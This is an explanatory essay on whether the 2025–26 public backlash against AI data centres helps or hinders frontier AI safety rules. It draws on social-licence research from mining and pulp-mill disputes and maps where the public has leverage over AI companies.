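# Public Backlash Against AI: Does It Help or Hinder Safety-Focused Governance?

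## The backlash against AI and the question it raises for safety policy

The backlash against AI is widespread hostility to artificial intelligence and the companies that build it. People express it in opinion polls, protests, lawsuits, votes and fights over local building projects. It is strongest as a political force in the United States, where by 2026 it was stopping data centres (warehouse-sized buildings full of the computers that run AI) and upsetting election campaigns. Meanwhile, a much smaller group of researchers, officials and campaigners has been trying to pass rules against AI's gravest dangers, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with its help or a loss of human control over it. Members of this group disagree about whether the wider anger helps them.

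Opponents of data centres won a major victory on 14 July 2026, when New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Executive Order 62, the country's first statewide moratorium on big new data centres. For up to a year, New York will withhold state environmental permits from new data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). Nearly 12 gigawatts of data-centre requests were then waiting to connect to the state's grid. One project at stake was a $19.4 billion facility that had worried residents of Genesee County. A member of Hochul's staff said the order would probably affect such projects if they still needed discretionary permits, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

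Hochul's order does not require any AI company to test a model, publish anything about its risks or delay its release. *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that her stated aims were to protect the environment and the power grid, and its headline points to how few data centres the state has. The study she ordered to guide the new rules is an environmental impact statement, according to *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (Beveridge & Diamond, 2026). If the order reduced the danger from advanced AI at all, it did so indirectly, by making computing power scarcer or by getting a state government used to refusing this industry.

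### What counts as a safety measure

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In local news, "developer" usually means the firm that wants to build a data center, which is often a different company. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, was referring to these builders when he attacked "predatory developers" in August 2026.

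Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* defines a data centre as a physical facility for the computers that store, process and transmit digital information. AI companies want these buildings for *compute*, the computing capacity they use to train and run models. Training creates the model, and running it means answering users' requests. The distinction matters because companies do the two jobs in different places. Andy Masley, a blogger who rebuts misconceptions about the environmental effects of data centres and also worries about catastrophic AI risk, estimates that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local campaign that has blocked one.

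*Preemption* occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It comes up often in American AI policy because state legislatures have written the main binding rules on advanced AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI rules.

*Safety-focused governance* means laws, standards and commitments that aim to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems. Many measures with that aim achieve little, so a narrower term is also useful. A *safety-relevant constraint* makes a frontier developer test, disclose, secure, submit to audit, delay, stop or pay for severe harm when it otherwise would not. By this definition, a law that requires a company to publish a document it already publishes constrains much less than it appears to, though it may still be worth having because the company can no longer choose to stop.

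With those terms in hand, it is possible to sort whatever the backlash wins under three labels.

A measure is *directly* safety-relevant if it imposes a constraint of that kind. California's SB 1047 would have done so. According to *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025), the bill would have required developers of large models to submit safety plans, undergo independent audits and accept liability for harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its milder successor, SB 53, which relies on transparency and whistleblower protections, is also directly safety-relevant.

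A measure is *indirectly* safety-relevant if it slows AI development in general, or if it builds a regulator that a later government could turn towards severe harms. The clearest example is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. The text filed in the Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI's dangers. The ban covers only construction, but lifting it would require AI legislation. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office presented the bill as a pause for the safety of humanity.

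All other policies are *unrelated*, however good they may be. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a broader bill than Hochul's order. New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists new electricity and water rates and labour protections among the bill's provisions. These may save households some money, but they don't affect whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

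The labels depend on what a measure makes companies do, not on why people support it. For example, voters who care only about their electricity bills could win a rule that slows a dangerous training run. A senator who talks about human extinction could also get a law passed that doesn't change what companies do.

By this test Hochul's order is indirect at best, and its effect looks tiny. Masley cites computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in a single state delays AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if companies build none of the blocked capacity elsewhere. The order gives regulatory experience to New York's environmental and utility departments, whose expertise is in water, power and permits. The state does have a direct measure, the RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for large frontier developers. Hochul signed it in December 2025, seven months before the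 moratorium.

### From the pause letter to the 2026 midterms

In March 2023 AI researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in training advanced models. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ten-year ban on state AI rules, and that September California enacted SB 53. In November 2025 Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey and seats on Georgia's utility commission. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, saw data centres as a factor in those races. In March 2026 protesters rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and on 25 March Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill. On 10 April an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Also in April, Maine's governor vetoed a statewide data-centre moratorium (Quartz, 2026).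 New York's legislature passed its moratorium on 4 June, Hochul signed her narrower order on 14 July, and Shapiro imposed new requirements on data-centre builders in Pennsylvania on 18 August. On 3 November, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on the ballot in ten states, and only one town voted in the industry's favour, according to reports collected in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

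### Does the pressure help, hinder or make no difference?

The hopeful view is that public anger makes it politically riskier to do nothing. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicted this in May 2025, when the industry was at a high point of influence in Washington. It drew on the history of cars, television and the internet, whose promoters also began by advertising the benefits. Problems piled up, the public demanded intervention, and politicians who had dismissed the complaints lost credibility. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, described to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) how the backlash could help in bargaining. If the White House fails to get the limited regulation it prefers, he said, "plan B is Bernie at the moment." A lawmaker who dislikes a construction ban then has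 a reason to vote for something more moderate.

Some campaigners want to go further and recruit people who are angry about AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who sees concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres as symptoms of one problem, unaccountable companies. He argues that safety advocates alone will never match the industry's money. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants to make unsafe AI bad for business and is happy to take "side roads" to get there. On the socialist left, Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) similarly supported the moratorium as leverage towards its real goal, democratic control of AI.

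The historical argument only predicts regulation in general, and governments tend to fix what people complain about. After the November votes, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) listed energy bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reported anger over utility costs and pollution. Politicians can address all of these concerns without changing the most capable models.

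In one version of the hopeful view, the backlash slows AI without any safety law. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) sets out the sequence that AI executives fear: voters revolt, Democrats compete to be toughest on AI, Republicans back away from the industry, fewer data centres get built, companies run short of compute, and investors lose confidence. Someone who wants AI to slow down could read the same list as a plan. Its weak step is the fall in data centre construction, because a company that is blocked in one county can usually try another.

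The pessimists think the anger does harm through several mechanisms. One is *crowding out*, in which one concern uses up the attention or political effort that another needs. Masley imagines two candidates, one who wants heavy regulation of AI companies to prevent catastrophe and one who wants to ban data centres. He suspects that voters would call the second candidate tougher on AI. After voting for a moratorium, a politician can claim to have dealt with the issue, and anyone who then proposes rules for frontier models is asking for a second AI bill. Masley is unsure about this, and he would change his mind if the backlash led to a national moratorium combined with strict export controls. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) similarly worry that the focus on buildings hides the companies' concentrated power.

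Companies can also respond to anger by spending money on people's complaints. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI was courting state and local officials over electricity, water and economic benefits, and that Meta had announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments, among others. Such efforts could calm a town without the company conceding anything on safety.

The most developed case against seeking public support is Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025. He argued that a mass movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, and that AI safety cannot supply one because the useful policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would already have been stuck with an unworkable demand. He expected causes that are easier to campaign on to take over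 such a movement, and opponents to blame respectable safety organisations for whatever its most extreme members did. The attack on Altman's home seven months later was the sort of event he had in mind. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, an activist group. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation.

Leicht also feared that a populist movement would politicise the subject. So far the data-centre fight has not split cleanly by party, as Schneier and Sanders noted in July. In Wisconsin, for example, the Republican candidate for governor ran advertisements attacking his Democratic opponent as too friendly to data centres. The fight could still become more partisan. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, reported that by late August the opposition to data centres had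 prompted President Trump to defend the industry.

Frontier developers have their own reasons to prefer one kind of rule to another, and these may influence how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judges the backlash. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that it "could be a corrective" but was unfocused, with too much of it concerned with water use and remedies such as data-centre bans. He added that public concern had not yet led to policy changes. The New York order, issued six months later, is one of the remedies he had called misdirected.

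The remaining possibility is that the backlash makes little difference because specialists settle safety rules among themselves. Few people defend this view outright, but it resembles how the safety field has worked. Transformer describes a field that for years preferred closed-door meetings with executives and policymakers, partly from fear that publicity would set off a race. SB 53 fits this pattern well, because after vetoing SB 1047 Newsom convened an expert working group whose recommendations shaped the new bill. Tran recounts this history but still wants a broad coalition, and her best evidence for one is the defeat of federal preemption.

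The defeat of preemption is the strongest evidence against the view that the public is irrelevant. Even Leicht credits popular feeling, channelled through the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, with winning over 99 senators. If preemption had passed, California could have written SB 53 but not enforced it. So the public may have protected the states' power to regulate while experts decided what went into the rules. If so, the hopeful view and the specialists' view are each right about a different stage. New York also doesn't fit the crowding-out argument well, because its safety law came first. A fairer test of Masley's worry would be a state that passed a moratorium and then took up a frontier bill.

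## How mining and energy firms win and lose a social licence

Mining, gas and paper companies faced angry neighbours long before AI companies did, and researchers have followed some of those disputes to the end. Their records show what the neighbours' opposition achieved, which is still uncertain for the backlash against AI. The main concept in this research is the *social licence to operate*, the continuing acceptance of a firm or project by the people it affects. A mine can hold every permit the law requires and still lack a social licence, and its opponents may then block its access road.

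### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "social licence" is usually credited to Jim Cooney, then director of international and public affairs at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome. He used it at a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997, according to *The social license to operate* (2019), a conference paper on the phrase's spread through mining. The year before, a disaster had struck a mine that Placer Dome operated on the Philippine island of Marinduque. Cooney argued that companies need both a government permit and the support of local communities and their allies. He was referring to mines in developing countries, according to CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada*.

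Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, searched old newspapers, speeches and theses and found that several people had used the term before Cooney. A Shell director warned an oil industry audience in June 1996 that a company could lose its social licence. The head of National Australia Bank said in August 1996 that banks had only a weak hold on theirs. That December, the deputy chairman of the mining company BHP said that any company needed a "social licence", or broad community consent, and admitted that BHP had mishandled the concerns of people living along the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea.

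None of them presented the phrase as their own invention, and Vanclay concluded that it was already in common use. He traced the idea, without the word "social", to a British inquiry into the future of companies that ran from 1993 to 1995. The inquiry's director told Vanclay that a former BP executive had recommended the concept, describing it as already common in the extractive industries. Vanclay never found out who coined the full phrase.

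The early users were mostly executives worried about their businesses. The Shell director listed the loss of the licence among a company's indirect costs, next to damage to its reputation. The phrase had no settled definition. When a new chief executive asked managers at the forestry company MacMillan Bloedel to improve its social licence, they could not find a definition, so they made up their own, "meeting social expectations beyond the law." The term later spread to other industries, and Vanclay's list of work on this includes a 2015 study by Hall and colleagues of how energy companies put it into practice.

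### What moves a project from refusal to acceptance

The best-known model comes from two consultants, Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, who drew the social licence as a pyramid with four levels. At the bottom, people *withhold* or withdraw the licence. They see the project as illegitimate and may work against it. The next level up is *acceptance*, where people tolerate the project, followed by *approval*, where they support it, and *identification*, where they see its success as their own.

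A company moves up these levels from refusal to acceptance by gaining *legitimacy*, which happens when residents come to believe that it follows the local rules, including customs not written into law. It moves from acceptance to approval by gaining *credibility*, once people have learned that it tells the truth and keeps its promises. Identification requires full *trust*, which the explanatory website *social license* describes as generally rare. A company can also move down, for instance by breaking a promise.

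Acceptance and approval are hard to tell apart from outside, since neither produces protest. Vanclay warns that an absence of protest does not even show that people have granted a licence, because they may be badly organised or think protest would fail.

Moffat and Zhang (2014) tried to measure what produces acceptance. They tracked opinion in an Australian mining region over time and used path analysis, a statistical method for estimating how far one factor influences another through a third. Trust in the company was crucial. Acceptance also depended on the mine's damage to social infrastructure (the services and facilities a community relies on), the quality of residents' contact with company staff, and *procedural fairness*, or whether residents thought the company dealt with them fairly.

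Two of those three factors concern how the company treats people, and the third concerns the mine's effects on them. So a company could presumably gain acceptance by sending better staff to meetings, without changing anything at the mine. But the result comes from a single region, and path analysis relies on the researchers' assumptions about what causes what. The cause could run the other way, since residents who already dislike a mine may well judge its staff to be unfair.

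Still, it fits what others have seen. A literature review by GISERA (2018), an Australian research alliance on the gas industry, found that companies tended to treat engagement as a transaction while communities cared more about the quality of the relationship. Deloitte's *AI and ethics* quotes the managing director of an oil company, who complained that he spent $7 million a year on community programmes and the same communities still interrupted his work.

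Seeking a community's consent early seems to cost firms less than facing delays later. Policy Innovations' *Corporate Social License and Community Consent* cites a World Resources Institute estimate that Shell may have avoided as much as $72 million in delay costs by working to get a community's consent to a project in the Philippines, a 1,200 percent return on what it spent seeking consent. The estimate rests on a guess about delays that never happened, so it can't be very precise.

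### What neighbours got from pulp mills

The most detailed evidence on whether companies that seek acceptance do less harm comes from pulp mills. In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) studied 14 mills in Washington state, Georgia, British Columbia, Australia and New Zealand. All of them made bleached pulp with the same production technology, so differences between them were more likely to come from their surroundings. The researchers deliberately chose some mills with excellent reputations and some without, rather than sampling at random. They conducted about 70 interviews with mill managers, head offices, regulators, activists and others.

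Pulp mills were a hard test for the idea of a social licence, because profits were thin and irregular and customers would rarely pay more for a cleaner product. Yet on average the mills emitted only 37 percent of the water pollutants that their permits allowed. Managers wanted a margin of safety, partly because they would lose their standing in the town if they violated a permit.

Neighbours had the most direct effect on smell. One mill spent $13 million on odour controls that no law required, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50 so far in the year of the interview. Regulators did not usually rank odour highly, since they thought it did little harm to health or ecosystems. At another mill, which thousands of motorists passed every day, managers were prepared to pay for condensers to remove a plume that was 99.5 percent water. Some mills tried what the researchers call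 "buying off" the community, offering a town better drinking water so that it would drop its objections to particular emissions.

How much neighbours could get from a mill depended on where they lived. Gunningham and colleagues compared two mills in the same American state, under the same laws and regulators. The one with an exemplary environmental record stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city that no longer depended on forest products, in view of downtown offices. The one with the lax record was the main employer in a small, remote town. In towns with few other jobs, people may call the odour "the smell of money." The lax mill's parent company was, if anything, the richer of the two.

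Social pressure could achieve only so much at any of the mills. In a later paper, *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009) wrote that, with few exceptions, the mills had made large and very expensive improvements only in response to regulations that were in force or on the way. Once the work had started, the mills often did more than the regulations required.

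Going far beyond what the law required could hurt a company financially. The American paper company Champion spent $330 million on its mill in Canton, North Carolina, and cut chlorinated pollution far below the level that federal rules eventually required. By then pulp prices had fallen, and the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors. Champion sold it in 1999.

### What a conflict costs a mine

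Mines give opponents more leverage than pulp mills do, because a mining company must spend billions before it sells anything. In *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*, Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014) tried to estimate what such opposition costs companies. They held 45 confidential interviews, mostly with people in mining, oil and gas companies, and analysed 50 prolonged or escalated conflicts around mines.

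Several interviewees estimated that a world-class mine costing $3 billion to $5 billion to build loses roughly $20 million in *net present value* (the value today of future money) for each week that production is delayed. The researchers checked this against the published accounts of a Latin American mine, where a nine-month delay in 2010 added $750 million to the cost of the project, or about $19 million a week.

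The $20 million figure applies to very large mines, though people often quote it as if it applied to mines in general. Delays during early exploration cost around $10,000 a day. The 50 conflicts are not typical either, because the researchers picked cases that were well documented or that they knew from their own fieldwork. Opponents blockaded the project in 25 of them, people died in 21, and companies suspended or abandoned the project in 15. These were serious conflicts, so the figures don't show that 30 percent of unpopular mines get stopped.

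The conflicts that led companies to suspend or abandon a project came disproportionately during the feasibility and construction stages, when a project is smaller and easier to fight. Later, the company has already invested its money in the site, changes cost more, and the government has revenue to protect.

Franks and colleagues also found that early conflict was more likely to make a company withdraw or fundamentally redesign the project. When conflict came later, the company was more likely to adapt the design or add social programmes, which compensate people for the damage without reducing it.

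Knowing how much conflict costs doesn't always make a company behave better. One company reviewed about a dozen of its projects and attributed more than $6 billion in costs over two years to non-technical risks, which include community conflict, slow permits and politics. Its board took notice, and the staff who handled community relations gained support. But another project built a 50 percent margin for conflict-related delay into its construction budget. Franks and colleagues warn that companies may get good at accounting for conflict without addressing its causes.

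### Two disputes from first grievance to outcome

The Quellaveco copper project in southern Peru shows how much a community can win before a mine is built. London-listed Anglo American planned to build the mine in a dry region and divert the area's main river. Highland farmers and some townspeople feared losing their water, and commercial growers downstream worried about irrigation. Protest and political mobilisation stalled the investment.

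A newly elected regional government then brought the parties together. After a long process, Anglo American agreed to take water from other sources and to restore the river's course completely once mining ended. In 2014 the company confirmed that the redesign had raised the estimated cost from $3.3 billion to $5 billion. The increase of about $1.7 billion is far more than companies usually spend on clinics and schools to win local support. The opponents did not get a veto, and Anglo American still meant to build the mine, but the redesign reduced the risk that had worried them most.

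According to Deloitte, the energy case began when three friends having tea on a farm in the Northern Rivers region of New South Wales, Australia, saw a drilling rig going up on a neighbour's land across the valley. They had never heard of *coal seam gas*, which companies extract from underground coal deposits, and had never considered activism. They soon became central to a movement against the industry.

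Franks and colleagues report that the bank Credit Suisse cut its valuation of the energy company AGL by 2.9 percent to allow for delays after local people opposed hydraulic fracturing at AGL's planned Gloucester gas project, also in New South Wales. In 2014 the state government suspended gas exploration licences in the Northern Rivers, and by 2015 it had bought back a petroleum exploration licence covering 500,000 hectares.

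In one sense this was a bigger victory than the one at Quellaveco, because the activists got rid of the industry locally. But the government bought the licence back, so the public paid at least some of the cost. The suspension covered only one region, and Deloitte's short account, written to make a point to business clients, does not cover whether companies drilled more elsewhere.

There is clearer evidence of a company looking elsewhere in India. The government revoked environmental permits for a bauxite mine in the state of Orissa in 2010, after long protests over Indigenous rights, land and the environment. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the mine could go ahead only if the area's village councils supported it, and all 12 rejected it. The company behind it, a subsidiary of Vedanta Resources, already had a refinery nearby and had to supply it with ore from other places. It also abandoned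 a $1.5 billion expansion of the refinery, so the villagers' victory did limit the business as a whole. However, some of the mining they had refused presumably happened near other people. Franks and colleagues point out more generally that when a company withdraws, it may reduce the damage or just move it elsewhere.

### Harms that fall on nobody in particular

In all these disputes, people bargained over things that would affect them directly, such as a smell, a river or a rig across the valley. Companies often settled by offering local benefits or a better process, and sometimes by improving the project. The public finds it much harder to bargain over a harm that it can't see, or one spread so thinly that no community bears much of it. This is the most important finding for AI, because a catastrophe could hurt people who live nowhere near the company or its data centres.

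Gunningham and colleagues explain why the licence is weaker for such harms. People must know that a harm has occurred or might occur, connect it with a particular business, agree on a demand and press it competently. Officials or customers must then take the demand seriously, because the public can usually enforce a social licence only through the law or the market.

Dioxin, a toxic by-product of bleaching pulp with chlorine, met all of these conditions even though it is invisible. In 1988 scientists found dioxins in shellfish near pulp mills in British Columbia. Greenpeace campaigned against the mills, and the province tightened its rules the following year. In 1991 it ordered mills to eliminate chlorinated organic compounds, the family that includes dioxin, from their discharges by December 2002. Greenpeace also organised a German boycott of chlorine-bleached paper. Between 1991 and 1998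 the highest discharge of these compounds among the province's mills fell from 6 kilograms per ton of pulp to about 0.7. Discharges fell much less in the United States, which had no such rule and exported less pulp to Europe.

Invisible harms can therefore become part of a social licence, but the dioxin campaign had unusual advantages. Laboratories could detect tiny amounts of dioxin, and the public already feared it. Gunningham and colleagues think that without this fear, the discovery would have ended up as a footnote in an obscure journal. Dioxin was also in nappies, coffee filters and tampons, so shoppers had a personal reason to care. And the provincial government wrote a binding rule, so the improvement did not depend on the mills' goodwill.

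Diesel exhaust had few of these advantages. Thornton and colleagues studied 16 small and medium-sized trucking companies in California and Texas in 2006. California's air regulator estimated that diesel trucks were causing 4,500 extra deaths a year in that state, a far worse harm than a bad smell. Yet the companies faced almost no social pressure over their emissions.

Emissions varied more than twentyfold between companies, mainly because newer, cleaner trucks made economic sense in some market niches and not in others. A new truck could cost $150,000. Congress had not forced old trucks off the road, because doing so would have ruined small businesses in virtually every district. Environmental groups did not push for it either.

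The firms in the trucking study were also small, obscure and short of money, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a diffuse harm. Large companies with reputations to protect, such as Walmart, UPS and FedEx, took voluntary steps to reduce their trucks' emissions. A big AI company is more like UPS than a small haulier, so it might respond more to public opinion. But Thornton and colleagues concluded that in markets like trucking, significant improvement was unlikely without strong and direct regulation.

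Local pressure can indirectly help with wider harms. The pulp mill managers who feared their neighbours' anger were also more careful to comply with their permits in general, and those permits covered pollutants that the neighbours could not smell. This works only if the permit already covers the harm.

### Does the idea serve the companies or the neighbours?

Critics think this record is unsurprising because companies developed the concept to protect themselves. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, revisit *Breaking New Ground*, a 2002 report that described an industry under threat from opposition groups. They argue that social licence emerged as a response to this opposition and a way to keep the industry viable. They grant that it made companies pay more attention to social issues, but argue that companies' focus on reducing their own risk did not match what communities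 wanted. In their view, social licence lacked any plan for developing a region together with the people who live there, or for restoring their confidence.

Kemp, Worden and Owen (2016) later made the objection more specific in *Differentiated social risk*, arguing that mining companies confuse risk to people with risk to projects. Suppose a mine might contaminate a town's water, and residents might block the road in response. If the company builds a sports centre and the residents stay at home, the risk to the project has fallen but the water is no safer. A manager who calls both risks "social risk" could report success. Kemp also worked with Franks on the cost-of-conflict study, and its warning about companies that merely budget for conflict reflects a similar concern.

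Other critics go further. Ehrnström-Fuentes and Kröger (2016) describe forestry companies embracing the idea of a social licence during intense conflicts with communities around their plantations and pulp mills. In *Social Licence to Operate*, Murrey, Jackson and Volonterio (2023) place the idea within the colonial logic of extracting resources from other people's land.

The word "licence" is also misleading, because someone who grants a licence can normally refuse it, and most of the people in these studies could only make a project slower and more expensive. The villagers in Orissa could block the project because a court had told the company that it needed their agreement. According to Policy Innovations, many companies resist the principle of community consent because they fear giving a small group a veto.

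*The Normativity of Social Licence* raises the difficulty that a community's approval of a project doesn't settle whether the project should go ahead. People may accept a dangerous plant because they need the jobs. Likewise, widespread opposition is a reason to examine a project closely, but it doesn't prove that the project is harmful.

Vanclay defends the concept despite the criticism. He thinks it helps explain why the same physical impact feels worse when people regard a project as illegitimate. He argues that, if used with some self-criticism, it can empower communities and push company staff to consider local views. He insists that companies have to earn a licence and cannot just announce that they have one. He also calls it a metaphor that nobody should try to measure, which puts him at odds with Moffat and Zhang's approach. It also puts him at odds with *Social licence to operate*,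 in which CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, offers companies research that measures and models their social licence. The critics' suspicion looks strongest in CSIRO's case, since its clients are the companies seeking acceptance.

Boutilier replies differently in *How inter-sectoral power relations condition the meaning of the social licence*. He thinks writers on the subject talk past one another because they imagine different balances of power between the people who grant the licence and those who seek it. This seems right, and the cases support it. "Social licence" meant something different in a company town whose residents had no other employer than in a city whose office workers could see the mill from their windows.

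The companies also lost control of how the phrase was used, and it became useful to their opponents. Cooney (2017), in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, observed that opponents of mining now assert the need for a social licence as an inviolable principle. In Canada, politicians and environmentalists regularly invoked the term in arguments over oil pipelines, although Cooney had been talking about foreign mines in 1997.

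Perhaps the best answer to Owen and Kemp is that governments can deliberately change the balance of power. In New Zealand, the Resource Management Act gave individuals the right to make submissions on a mill's permit and to challenge changes to it. One mill received 169 submissions in 1994 and 1995, and 32 people spoke at the hearings. Managers there told Gunningham and colleagues that they had become much more responsive to local environmental concerns because an unhappy community could now hold up a new project for years. In British Columbia, managers worried about a published government scorecard of each mill's environmental record. One said the scorecard kept his company in compliance because regulators were "more forgiving" than the public.

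## Where the public can withhold consent from AI companies

The mining and pulp-mill disputes suggest four questions to ask about any fight between a company and the people around it. Whom does the project affect? What can those people refuse? What does the company lose if they refuse? What would they accept in exchange for their consent?

Natelli Investments, a property developer, planned a 250-megawatt data centre in Wake County, North Carolina, with six buildings about 70 feet tall on roughly 190 acres. It would have affected the neighbours most and, less directly, everyone on the same grid. Officials had to approve the land's annexation and rezoning, so residents could put pressure on them, and did so through petitions, protests and public meetings. Natelli then withdrew its applications, citing zoning changes that had delayed construction, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune.

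Companies now often offer to protect household electricity bills in exchange for consent. Microsoft has promised to pay utility rates high enough that its data centres don't raise residential prices, and to forgo local tax breaks. Anthropic has pledged to cover the grid costs its facilities create. Both examples come from *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* (Garimella, 2026), a blog post written after almost a year of studying data centres.

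### Six things AI companies need from other people

Land is only one *leverage point*, meaning something an AI company needs and others can refuse.

| What the company needs | Who can refuse it | How the company can get round a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Land, power and water permits | Thousands of local governments, plus state agencies and utilities | Build somewhere else |
| Training data | Millions of authors and users, and a few large platforms | Use data it already holds, or buy from someone else |
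| Staff | Tens of thousands of employees, a few of them very hard to replace | Raise pay, hire others, automate the work |
| Customers | Over a billion users and a small number of very large buyers | Do without the ones who leave |
| Investors | Funds, foundations and individual shareholders | Sell shares to someone else |
| Permissive laws | Congress, state legislatures and governors | Lobby, fund candidates, seek preemption |

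**Permits.** Garimella argues that, for the first time in twenty years, ordinary people control something the big technology companies need. Ellmen (2026) reports in *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* that more than 500 American municipalities have blocked or curbed new data centres. Some towns let voters decide directly. *Community Permission* describes how officials in Port Washington, Wisconsin, must win a referendum before they offer incentives to future projects.

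A company that one county refuses can still try the next, but that may be getting harder. The trade publication Data Center Frontier, in *AI Infrastructure's Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance*, finds that local resistance is leaving fewer politically viable sites. Garimella points to polls in which roughly 70 percent of people in both parties oppose data centres whether or not they live near one, so residents of the next county may be just as opposed.

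Still, a refusal probably costs a data-centre builder less than a blockade costs the owner of a half-built mine. Maxx Kossof, an executive at a Chicago developer, said in January that builders who feared losing a zoning fight were considering selling their sites once they had secured power, which is scarce and makes a site more valuable (Fortune, 2026). Residents can also do much less about existing campuses, where companies train today's models.

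**Training data.** Data owners often learn that a company wants their data only after the company has copied it. The facial-recognition firm Clearview AI had indexed more than three billion images from the internet before The New York Times exposed it in January 2020. Twitter then sent Clearview a letter telling it to stop, and YouTube and Facebook followed. The outcry came too late to stop Clearview from building its database, but according to *Why AI Needs a Social License* (Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills, 2022), an article by consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), it kept the company from selling its software for contact tracing during the pandemic.

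All three platforms now belong to companies that train their own frontier models. These companies have good reason to keep the data from rivals but little reason to keep it out of AI training altogether. Authors and artists have a stronger motive to refuse, but each holds a tiny share of the data, and they mostly rely on copyright lawsuits to act together.

Employees have the most concentrated leverage over AI companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a LinkedIn count that puts the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at about 26,000 in July 2026. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* reports that Meta offered a few top researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests how much it would cost to lose them.

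Employees also have a financial reason to stay. Axios reports that 600 OpenAI employees sold stock worth $6.6 billion, or $11 million each on average. Workers at Samsung Electronics in South Korea threatened to strike for a larger share of the profits from the AI chip boom, and they reached a deal. Unlike most American technology workers, they had a union.

Employee walkouts may also be losing their power. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If AI takes over more of the research too, a walkout will disrupt a company less.

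**Customers.** The AI industry has more than a billion users, so losing one has little effect. Widespread hostility could slow adoption, though, and Axios notes that protest helped slow the spread of nuclear power. A few buyers are large enough to make demands, but their demands may differ from those of safety campaigners. Ellmen recounts that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove guardrails that stop its models from selecting targets autonomously, and Anthropic resisted.

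**Investors.** In 2024 the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together bought 250,000 Anthropic shares for $7.5 million because they thought the company's mission suited theirs. The price has since risen about 50-fold, according to Ellmen. That would make the stake worth about $375 million, or about 0.025% of Anthropic's then-expected $1.5 trillion valuation when it listed on the stock market. If the foundations sold in protest, somebody else would own the shares and Anthropic would lose nothing directly.

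Investors matter more when a company is raising new money, because a low share price then means less cash. Pandey (2026) reported in *AI's four colliding crises* that by mid-November the projected value of Anthropic's listing was roughly $600 billion below what investors had envisioned months earlier. But she blames the financial trouble mainly on doubts about whether the industry's spending will pay off, so it's hard to attribute much of that drop to the backlash.

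Companies tell investors that public hostility is a risk. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, warned in its prospectus that governments might restrict or prohibit AI if people saw it as too disruptive to society. Another technology company's annual report for February 2025, reproduced in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), lists lawsuits, reputational damage and regulatory scrutiny among the possible results of harm done by its AI. A company can reduce these risks to itself without making anyone safer, and Kemp and her colleagues made the same complaint about mining. Morgan Stanley's strategists found that the investors they met were worried mainly about job losses and electricity bills.

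**Legislators.** Only lawmakers can bind every American developer at once. A company can't escape their rules by moving to the next county, but it can try to influence who gets elected. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections), started with $140 million. Employees of the big AI companies have formed a rival, the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations. Voters have less precise control over AI here than in a local vote on a single data centre, because choosing a senator also means voting on issues such as taxes and abortion.

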